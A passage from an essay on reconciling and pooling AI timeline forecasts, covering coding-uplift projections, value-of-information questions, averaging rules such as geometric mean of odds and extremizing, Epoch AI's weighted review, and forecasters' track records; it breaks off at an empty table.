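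They therefore added two other methods in August, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' software engineers. They prefer the uplift method because it has a more natural endpoint, since an automated coder is defined by its value to the company, and because its answer depends less on acceleration. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since AI that gives no help has an uplift of one. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

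| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but people may exaggerate how much a tool helps them. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The disagreement over present uplift moves the milestone's date by 20 months, while uncertainty about the uplift needed to reach the milestone, from 20 to 32, moves it by less than four months.

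Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. This agreement is probably only weak evidence, because the same three people chose the inputs. Each method also determines only how much effective compute is needed, so an error in the projection of compute would affect all three dates. After weighting the methods and applying their own judgment, they gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), if development goes as fast as technically feasible. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070.

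### Searching for informative early questions

The AI Futures Project chose its indicators by judgment, while the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good ones systematically. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about whether AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. Each person named events, at least 10% likely, that would substantially change their forecast. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

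The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their later forecast. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. A simple measure of this kind is the average squared change in the forecast, as a percentage of the change that would come from learning the final outcome itself. For the panel in the first example, whose forecast would go from 24% to 45% or 15%, that works out as

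(0.3 × 0.21² + 0.7 × 0.09²) / (0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 10%.

An event that would raise the same forecast from 24% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, scores about 2%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The best platform question, about success in making superintelligent AI safe, scored 0.28%, and one about machines reaching parity with human intelligence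 scored 0.14%.

So even the best early question would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The comparison was also a bit unfair to the platforms, whose users hadn't chosen questions for how informative they are about extinction. A question about human-level AI could be useless for that purpose and still very informative about full automation of labor. The same search with a timeline milestone as the final question would be more useful for reconciling dates, but nobody seems to have run it. Repeating the full process would mean conducting more than 20 interviews and writing dozens of questions, though McCaslin and colleagues think that shorter interviews and language models could reduce the work.

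### Forecasts that start from a scenario

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the total-probability rule on a larger scale to study the US economy. It surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much as LEAP had done, and asked respondents for their own probability of each scenario. This avoids the problem with LEAP's 23%, which was a forecast of other panelists' votes. Respondents also forecast growth, employment and inequality, overall and within each scenario.

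On average, economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual growth of only 2.5%, a little above official forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5%, with labor force participation falling from 62% to 55% by 2050.

These answers are another reason not to read low bond yields as a sign of long timelines. If investors think like these economists, real yields would rise only about one percentage point even if everyone were sure of rapid progress.

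Karger and colleagues had both conditional and overall forecasts, so they could also divide the experts' disagreement into parts, as in the example of the platform and the panel. Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Settling the timeline would therefore leave most of the experts' dispute about growth unresolved.

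Anyone with such data can also check it for coherence, because a person's overall forecast of average growth should equal the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the probabilities they assign. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% with it and 2.5% overall, must expect 2.25% on average in the other scenarios. The check has to use individual answers, not group medians.

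### What a bridging question needs

A question that connects several sources has to mean the same thing to all of them, with the same deadline and resolution criteria. Sanders asked Christiano to fill in the ten steps with his own probabilities, but Christiano couldn't because he didn't know exactly what "algorithms for AGI" or "massively scale" meant. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* recommends that people put their own numbers into each other's models in this way, but this only works if the parts are clearly defined.

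The question should also resolve well before the milestone, and its answer should be in real doubt. The hardest requirement may be that it matters to everyone involved. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger found fairly different questions informative. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. The answer to a question chosen by one side might therefore barely change the other side's forecast.

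Finally, every source has to forecast the milestone both if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. Published forecasts rarely include these conditional estimates, but Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects them by pairing the extinction question with each of four early indicators.

METR's time horizon comes closest to connecting existing timeline forecasts. The LEAP experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months. Using that instead of Kokotajlo's four months in the simplified calculation moves the automated coder from autumn 2029 to mid-2032. Changing this one measurable input therefore shifts the date by almost three years, although LEAP's forecast soon looked too slow. The time horizon can't yet be connected to LEAP's date for AGI, because the panelists haven't forecast AGI under different time horizons. LEAP could fix this by choosing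 a time horizon that AI is about as likely as not to reach by the end of 2028, then asking panelists for the chance of AGI by 2040 if AI reaches it and if AI doesn't.

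## Rules for averaging forecasts

If LEAP asked its panel about AGI under different time horizons, it would get hundreds of answers to each question, and someone would have to combine them into one, which statisticians call pooling. The five common pooling methods can give median dates many years apart from the same answers.

### Five rules and three forecasters

Maya, the invented forecaster, now has two colleagues. Leo expects the milestone very soon, and Ines thinks there is an even chance it won't come this century. The results of pooling their forecasts in five ways appear below their individual curves.

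| Chance by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 2040 |
| Leo | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 2030 |
| Ines | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 2100 |
| Mean of probabilities | 20% | 37% | 48% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 2043 |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 80% | 2040 |
| Mean of quantiles | 2% | 9% | 20% | 38% | No answer | No answer | 2057 |
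| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 21% | 40% | 61% | 74% | 88% | 2045 |
| The same, extremized | 1% | 12% | 35% | 66% | 83% | 95% | 2045 |

The mean of probabilities is the ordinary average for each year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecaster i gives to arrival by year t, and there are n forecasters, the pooled curve is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The median instead takes the middle probability for each year. In this example, that is always Maya's, so Leo's and Ines's forecasts could become much more extreme without changing the result.

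The mean of quantiles averages years. If Qᵢ(p) is the year in which forecaster i's curve reaches probability p, then

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n.

The pooled 50% date is the average of 2040, 2030 and 2100. The pooled curve stops at 50% because Ines gave no date for any higher probability.

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p first becomes odds, p/(1 − p). The rule multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

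o = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and F = o / (1 + o).

The three forecasters' odds for 2040 are 1, 9 and 0.031. The product of these odds is 0.278, and its cube root is 0.653, which converts to a pooled probability of 40%.

Extremizing makes a pooled forecast more confident by raising its odds to a power d greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. The table uses d = 1.5, which turns 40% into 35% and 61% into 66%. The median date stays at 2045 because odds of 1 remain 1 when raised to any power. Extremizing therefore can't bring two median dates closer together.

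### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

Years have no upper limit, so one very late answer can dominate their mean. If Ines moved her 50% point from 2100 to 2400, the mean of the three medians would jump from 2057 to 2157. The same change would lower the mean of the probabilities for 2050 by at most about three percentage points, even if her 10% fell to zero.

The mean of quantiles and the mean of probabilities can also have very different shapes. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) shows this with two bell-shaped forecasts whose centers are three standard deviations apart. For example, one expert might expect a milestone around 2035 and another around 2065, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The mean of quantiles is then a single bell around 2050, as narrow as the originals, while the mean of probabilities has two humps,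 one around 2035 and one around 2065.

Each expert gives about a 14% chance of arrival between 2045 and 2055, and so does the mean of probabilities. The mean of quantiles gives 38%. The higher figure makes sense if the experts are reading the same evidence with different errors, since the errors may cancel out. It makes much less sense if one expert is right about how AI works and the other is wrong, because then neither theory makes arrival around 2050 especially likely.

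Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two rules in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Both rules produce a pooled forecast with the same mean, but averaging quantiles always gives a smaller variance. It was also more accurate on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti found in 2017 that averaging quantiles beat both averaging probabilities and a geometric rule when the individual forecasts had large biases.

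Studies of expert judgment, however, give evidence against averaging quantiles. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) used data from 49 such studies. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the claim that the averaged quantiles were accurate. Averaging quantiles produces narrow forecasts, which are good only if the experts weren't overconfident to begin with.

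As a compromise between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles, Taylor and Meng propose averaging the curves along a slanted line, at the angle that would have worked best on past data. An electricity company can choose an angle this way every day, but there is no past data for the first arrival of AGI. For AI timelines, averaging probabilities seems safer than averaging quantiles, mainly because some forecasters think the milestone may never come, and averaging quantiles can't handle that.

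If the number of forecasters is odd and their curves all rise steadily, taking the median probability for each year gives the same combined curve as taking the median year for each probability. For example, if more than half of the forecasters give at least a 50% chance by 2040, the median probability for 2040 is at least 50%, and the median year for reaching 50% is 2040 or earlier. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), suspected that this was a theorem but hadn't found a proof. Hora and colleagues had already proved it, under certain conditions, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013).

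### What the forecasters know in common

The right way to pool forecasts also depends on whether the forecasters have seen the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a coin picked at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of the picked coin land heads, so each should put the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The pooled probability should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips.

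The odds start at 1 to 1 and double with each independent head, so one head gives 2 to 1 (a probability of 2/3) and two give 4 to 1 (4/5). If two forecasters each see a different head, both forecast 2/3. Every kind of average also gives 2/3, while extremizing with d = 2 gives the correct 4/5. But both would also forecast 2/3 if they had seen the same head, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremize.

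The coin example works because the forecasters started at 50%. Suppose two people start with a 10% chance of some milestone by 2035, and each finds separate evidence that triples the odds. Each now says 25%. With both pieces of evidence, the odds would be nine times the original 1 to 9, or even, so the pooled answer should be 50%. Extremizing their 25% with d = 2 moves it in the wrong direction, to 10%. Extremizing has to move the forecast away from the forecasters' shared starting point, and hardly anyone agrees on what that is for AGI by a given year.

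Evidence for extremizing comes mostly from shorter-term questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) pooled forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. Their rule, which extremizes averaged log odds, beat several widely used alternatives. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the plain geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean of probabilities. Extremizing with d = 1.55 reduced the error to 0.111, but that was roughly the best exponent for those same questions. The gains are small, and AI forecasters mostly read the same benchmark results and each other's posts, so there is little case for extremizing their timelines.

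The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters most when the probabilities are small. In an example from Adamczewski, two forecasters give 10% and 1%. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean of the probabilities falls to 5.05% and the geometric mean of the odds to 1.0%. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the change from 1% to 0.1%, which is useful if the forecaster has a reason for the lower number but harmful if it is just a way of writing "very unlikely".

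*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean for the same case, in which two experts give 10% and 1%. Someone who is sure that one expert is right, but has no idea which, should say 5.5%, by the law of total probability. This argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks both experts hold part of the evidence.

Pooling odds has a further problem with timelines, because the result depends on whether you pool the cumulative curves or the separate periods. The three forecasters give arrival between 2036 and 2050 chances of 35%, 15% and 9%, and the geometric mean of odds for that period is 17%. But the pooled curve in the table rises from 21% in 2035 to 61% in 2050, which gives the same period about 41%. Pooling the odds separately for "by 2035", "2036 to 2050" and "later or never" gives chances that add up to only 77%. With the mean of probabilities they add up to 100%, and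 the middle period gets 20% whether you average the curves or the periods. Anyone who pools odds should say which they pooled.

### When forecasters mostly agree

Maya, Leo and Ines disagree widely. The choice of averaging rule hardly matters for the individual AGI forecasts that eight members of Samotsvety published in January 2023 (Samotsvety, 2023). They put the chance of AGI by 2050 at between 44% and 75%. The mean is 63%, the median 65% and the geometric mean of odds 63%. Samotsvety (2022) dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling the odds, and doing the same here gives 64%.

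Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave years for a 50% chance of AGI that average 2041, with a median of 2038. Two of them gave no year for a 90% chance because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI altogether, so Samotsvety's average of 2164 covers only the other six. Leaving out the two makes the group look more confident than it was. Counting them as later than everyone else puts the median year for a 90% chance at about 2225.

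### What happens with thousands of AI researchers

ESPAI's respondents disagree much more than Samotsvety's members. Grace and colleagues took the mean of respondents' probabilities to get their published dates. Adamczewski also tried the median, and for every milestone he charted, the median started below the mean and later rose above it. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities, and a minority who give high ones pull the mean up. For later years, most respondents are nearly certain, and a doubtful minority pulls the mean down.

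Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the extreme case. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves are at very low probabilities. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two big clusters, near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled probability of 50% would describe almost nobody's view. Most respondents are close to certain of FAOL by 2500, but a sizable group isn't. This explains why the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843. As long as a quarter of the curves are near zero, the mean can't go much above 75%. Opinion about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is also skewed, but not split into two camps.

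The other rules fail on these data. Among the people who named years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. The mean is so large because each answer of "never" was counted as 100 million years.

The geometric mean of odds fails when any forecast is 0% or 100%. At least half of the people asked for probabilities gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, and a single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%. A single 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur, the mean is undefined. This happens even when nobody answered 0% or 100%, because the fitted curves get so close to those limits that a computer rounds them to exactly 0% or 100%. Computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so the rounding favors high probabilities.

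One fix is to cap the forecasts, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. Adamczewski found that the result depends heavily on the cap. With a cap at odds of about 1 to 10, so that no forecast counts as much below 10% or above 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary mean. Similarly, if we limit Maya, Leo and Ines's probabilities to between 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds is within two percentage points of the ordinary mean at every date in the table.

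Using the ordinary mean is a bit like refusing to believe anyone who claims to be more than 90% sure. Adamczewski thinks that is too strict, since half of the survey's respondents had to name the years for 10% and 90%. It seems less strict for answers like 0%, given how badly people handle small probabilities on a percentage scale. He prefers the median, mostly because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but his confidence that it's an improvement is "very low".

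### One curve for two milestones

All these rules assume that the forecasters are predicting the same event. If they aren't, the rules still produce what looks like a timeline curve.

Suppose somebody is certain that milestone A will arrive in 2030 and milestone B in 2060. Averaging the two cumulative probability curves gives 50% for every year from 2030 to 2059. A reader would take this for deep uncertainty, but the forecaster has none. The 50% is the chance that a milestone picked by coin toss has arrived by that year, and it doesn't change when A arrives on schedule.

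Adamczewski nevertheless recommends a merged curve for HLMI and FAOL. He gives the two milestones equal weight and takes the median of his interpolated curves.

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| The two merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figures put the 50% point for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

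He thinks the two questions ask the same thing in different words. He also thinks a single headline number will spread whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets people pick the one they like. Six of the seven citing papers he counted gave only the HLMI date, which suggests he is right about how readers use the results. He would rather report a range than a single year, and suggests saying that experts think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

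But the merged row is hard to interpret. Its 80% date is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI, even though half of its weight is on a milestone that respondents expected much later. That can only come from the change of method, mainly the switch from mean to median. Differences between the merged curve and the published HLMI curve therefore reflect the pooling method more than AI researchers' views.

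The result also depends on the weights. Averaging the HLMI and FAOL probabilities equally, with linear interpolation between the points in the table, gives a combined forecast that reaches 50% in about 2080. Weighting by the number of respondents, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, moves that date about 12 years earlier. Weights normally reflect trust in each forecaster, but both groups here are random samples of the same researchers. The weights therefore reflect only how much each question should count, which can't be determined from the survey data.

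If HLMI and FAOL really are one event, these objections don't rule out merging them. Merging them is then like merging the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and the curve is a rough estimate of one date, with a lot of noise from question wording. That is a fair summary for a newspaper but a poor input for further calculations, because anyone comparing it with LEAP's AGI forecast would have no definition to convert. The merger also hides the survey's strangest result, the gap between the two answers.

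### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, went much further in a review of forecasts from 2022 and earlier, later updated with Samotsvety's 2023 numbers. Eight staff members weighted each source by how much they trusted it, and Epoch averaged their weights. The review is now mainly of historical interest, but few people have tried to pool so many kinds of timeline forecast, and readers can see how the results were calculated.

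| Source | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Pooled models | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
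| *Judgments* | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Pooled judgments | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model estimates the computing power that transformative AI would need, using comparisons with brains and evolution. The semi-informative priors model mostly leaves out such details and bases its estimate on how long researchers have tried to build AI without succeeding.

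Epoch AI pooled the models with a weighted mean of probabilities. It reasoned that each model starts from different assumptions, so a weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right, and the weighted mean then follows from the law of total probability. It pooled people's judgments with the geometric mean of odds because those judgments already take many arguments into account.

The distinction is sensible, but the models don't fit it very well. The law of total probability applies only to assumptions that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. But the brain comparison and the historical record could both be informative, and all five models could be wrong.

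The result for the models depends heavily on the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and another gave it 14%. With the probabilities in the table, the first set of weights gives about a 41% chance by 2050 and the second gives 16%. Epoch AI warns that the pooled dates are even more sensitive to the pooling rule. The pooled median for the models is especially fragile because the curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year after 2050, so a five-point change moves the date by a decade. The judgments are closer together, and an ordinary weighted mean of them also gives 57% by 2050.

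The Samotsvety row shows how much the dates can change before any weighting. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each of the eight members' forecasts and then pooled the odds. This put the 90% date at 2104, sixty years before Samotsvety's own average. It put the 10% date at 2024, although none of the eight had given a year before 2025. An average can't be earlier than all of its inputs, so the curve fitting must have moved the 10% date to 2024.

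Epoch AI also warns that the sources define AGI or transformative AI differently, and that readers should take the pooled timelines with "an extra pinch of salt". This may be the biggest problem with the review. The pooled judgments mix forecasts of when AI will pass a Turing test, do every task in the economy, or transform the world. The whole brain emulation model forecasts when people could simulate a human brain, rather than AI itself. Epoch AI suggests treating its result as a latest date for AI in case other methods fail, but still included it in the average, with a weight of only 3%.

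*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* raises a similar objection to one of the review's sources. Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to automate scientific and technological progress, but he drew on technical reports about transformative AI. According to the post, this needs justification, especially if AI that can automate such progress would come much sooner than transformative AI.

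### When to publish separate curves

A forecast for a harder milestone can still be useful when it is left out of an average. If reaching that milestone implies reaching an easier one, the forecast probability for the harder milestone by a given date is a minimum for the easier one by the same date. This uses the forecast without treating it as an answer to a question about the easier milestone.

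A reasonable test before pooling answers to two questions is whether one forecaster could coherently give them very different dates. A forecaster clearly could for Metaculus's "general AI" and LEAP's AGI, so they need separate curves unless somebody first adjusts them for the difference in definitions. Answers to the same HLMI question in two formats can be pooled, because a coherent forecaster would give similar dates in both. HLMI and FAOL are a borderline case. Publishing both estimates, always in the same sentence, would address most of Adamczewski's worry about selective quotation.

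80,000 Hours keeps the forecasts separate in its review. It lists the year by which each of five groups expects a 25% chance of AGI, alongside the definition used and the group's strengths and weaknesses. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility but that many experts expect it to take much longer. This conclusion is vaguer than 2045, but readers can see which group and definition each date came from.

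Keeping the curves separate only helps if each is labeled with the right definition. The 80,000 Hours table gives Samotsvety the same four-part definition as Metaculus, which includes robotics. But Samotsvety's own post defines AGI only as passing a demanding Turing test. Samotsvety also told its forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit", and the eight of them may not all have been forecasting quite the same thing.

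Separate curves also make sense for a single milestone when opinion is split, as it is for FAOL. Adamczewski's chart shades the middle half of respondents around the pooled curve. In his merged data, that half gives automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103. For FAOL alone, a histogram of answers for one year, such as 2100, would be clearer still, because shading can't show two camps with few people between them.

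## Weighting sources by accuracy and independence

Every average gives each source a weight, even if the weights are all equal. In its pooled judgments, Epoch AI gave the forecasting team Samotsvety five times as much weight as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), because Epoch's staff trusted Samotsvety more. That could be justified if Samotsvety had been more accurate on similar questions or had information the other sources lacked. A large sample doesn't justify a larger weight by itself, since ESPAI's 2,778 respondents could all be wrong in the same direction.

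### How the forecasters have done so far

The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a good comparison of experts with superforecasters because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

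| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, superforecasters especially. But over all 38 questions the two were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best group and the worst. Experts were less accurate on questions such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Their median forecast for 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, which happened to make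 them more accurate on AI.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than picking the better group could have. But the median was no more accurate than a simple extension of the recent trend.

Forecasts by people with much earlier timelines have also been scored. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

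| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
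| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The second starting figures include OpenAI's o3 model, announced after the survey had begun collecting forecasts.)

That is a respectable record, particularly on the benchmarks. Respondents could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it, though only 58% did for revenue. Well under half of the respondents gave a usable range.

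LEAP has been too slow on nearly every AI benchmark it has forecast. METR's time-horizon result of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 nearly matched the 3.4 hours that LEAP's experts had expected for the end of the year, and the Forecasting Research Institute got similar medians from superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). A few months earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert had predicted a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed. (The set had only 15 problems, so this means it solved five.)

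LEAP's forecasts about mathematics were slower still. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. In ESPAI's December 2024 round, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. OpenAI's AI solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids that September, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

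LEAP's scores may not show who predicted this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for the end of 2027 because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution. The question for that date will almost certainly resolve no, giving Mayland a squared error of 0.0004 and someone who gave 50% because they expected a solution in 2026 an error of 0.25. Mayland deserves his score for reading the rules well, but the difference between those scores is a poor reason to trust him over the other forecaster on the speed of AI.

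Todd's comparison, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress more than experts did, also covered company leaders. They were the main group that overestimated it, though only slightly, since what they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. The comparison was informal, and Todd chose which statements to include.

The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on famous forecasters. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 had come true. Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had each missed a date in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and it counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of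 OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. AI solved one about nine months after the deadline, so McLau's date was much closer than ESPAI's 2054.

The scenario *AI 2027* was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, something the scenario put two years away would take two years and eight months.

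### From benchmarks to the 2040s

To turn a record into a weight, one could multiply the probabilities each group gave to what happened. For the four AI results in the tournament, the experts' product is 65 times the superforecasters', which would justify almost ignoring the superforecasters if the four results were separate pieces of evidence. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who misjudged that would have done badly on all of them. If they count as a single result, the experts' advantage is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1.

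Even that advantage applies only to tests that resolved within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views about the long run, so giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly have changed the combined answer, though accuracy may still be a useful guide.

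In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). People can have short timelines without expecting different benchmark scores. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several more decades, disagree largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about the distance to HLMI, which another year of results on those benchmarks can't settle.

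Progress on benchmarks may also be far ahead of broad automation. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback, unlike the work of a research team that shares millions of lines of code. Todd points out that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Revenue is evidence on the other side. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and their combined rate passed $100 billion in July.

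Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even the best AI forecasters have a good record only on technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and roughly how much computing power the largest training run would use. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

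A good technical record is a stronger reason to give a forecaster extra weight on HLMI than on LEAP's AGI. HLMI only has to be feasible, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, so a law or a trade war could delay it by years. The evidence is thin for both milestones, because most of the tournament's questions are still open and the next batch resolves in 2030.

### Correcting a known bias

If a source has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress, it seems reasonable to move its dates earlier instead of just trusting it less. The case for this is strongest when the cause of the errors is known. Todd set many of his early forecasts halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the fast trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who still makes these mistakes will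 probably underestimate progress again.

A simple correction divides the remaining wait by the factor b by which earlier waits were too long. Since there is no guarantee that an error on benchmarks carries over in full, an exponent k can reduce the correction:

corrected wait = original wait / bᵏ

The correction applies in full when k = 1 and not at all when k = 0. The results below are for LEAP's conditional median of 2050 for AGI, about 24 years after the survey.

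| Record used | b | k = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
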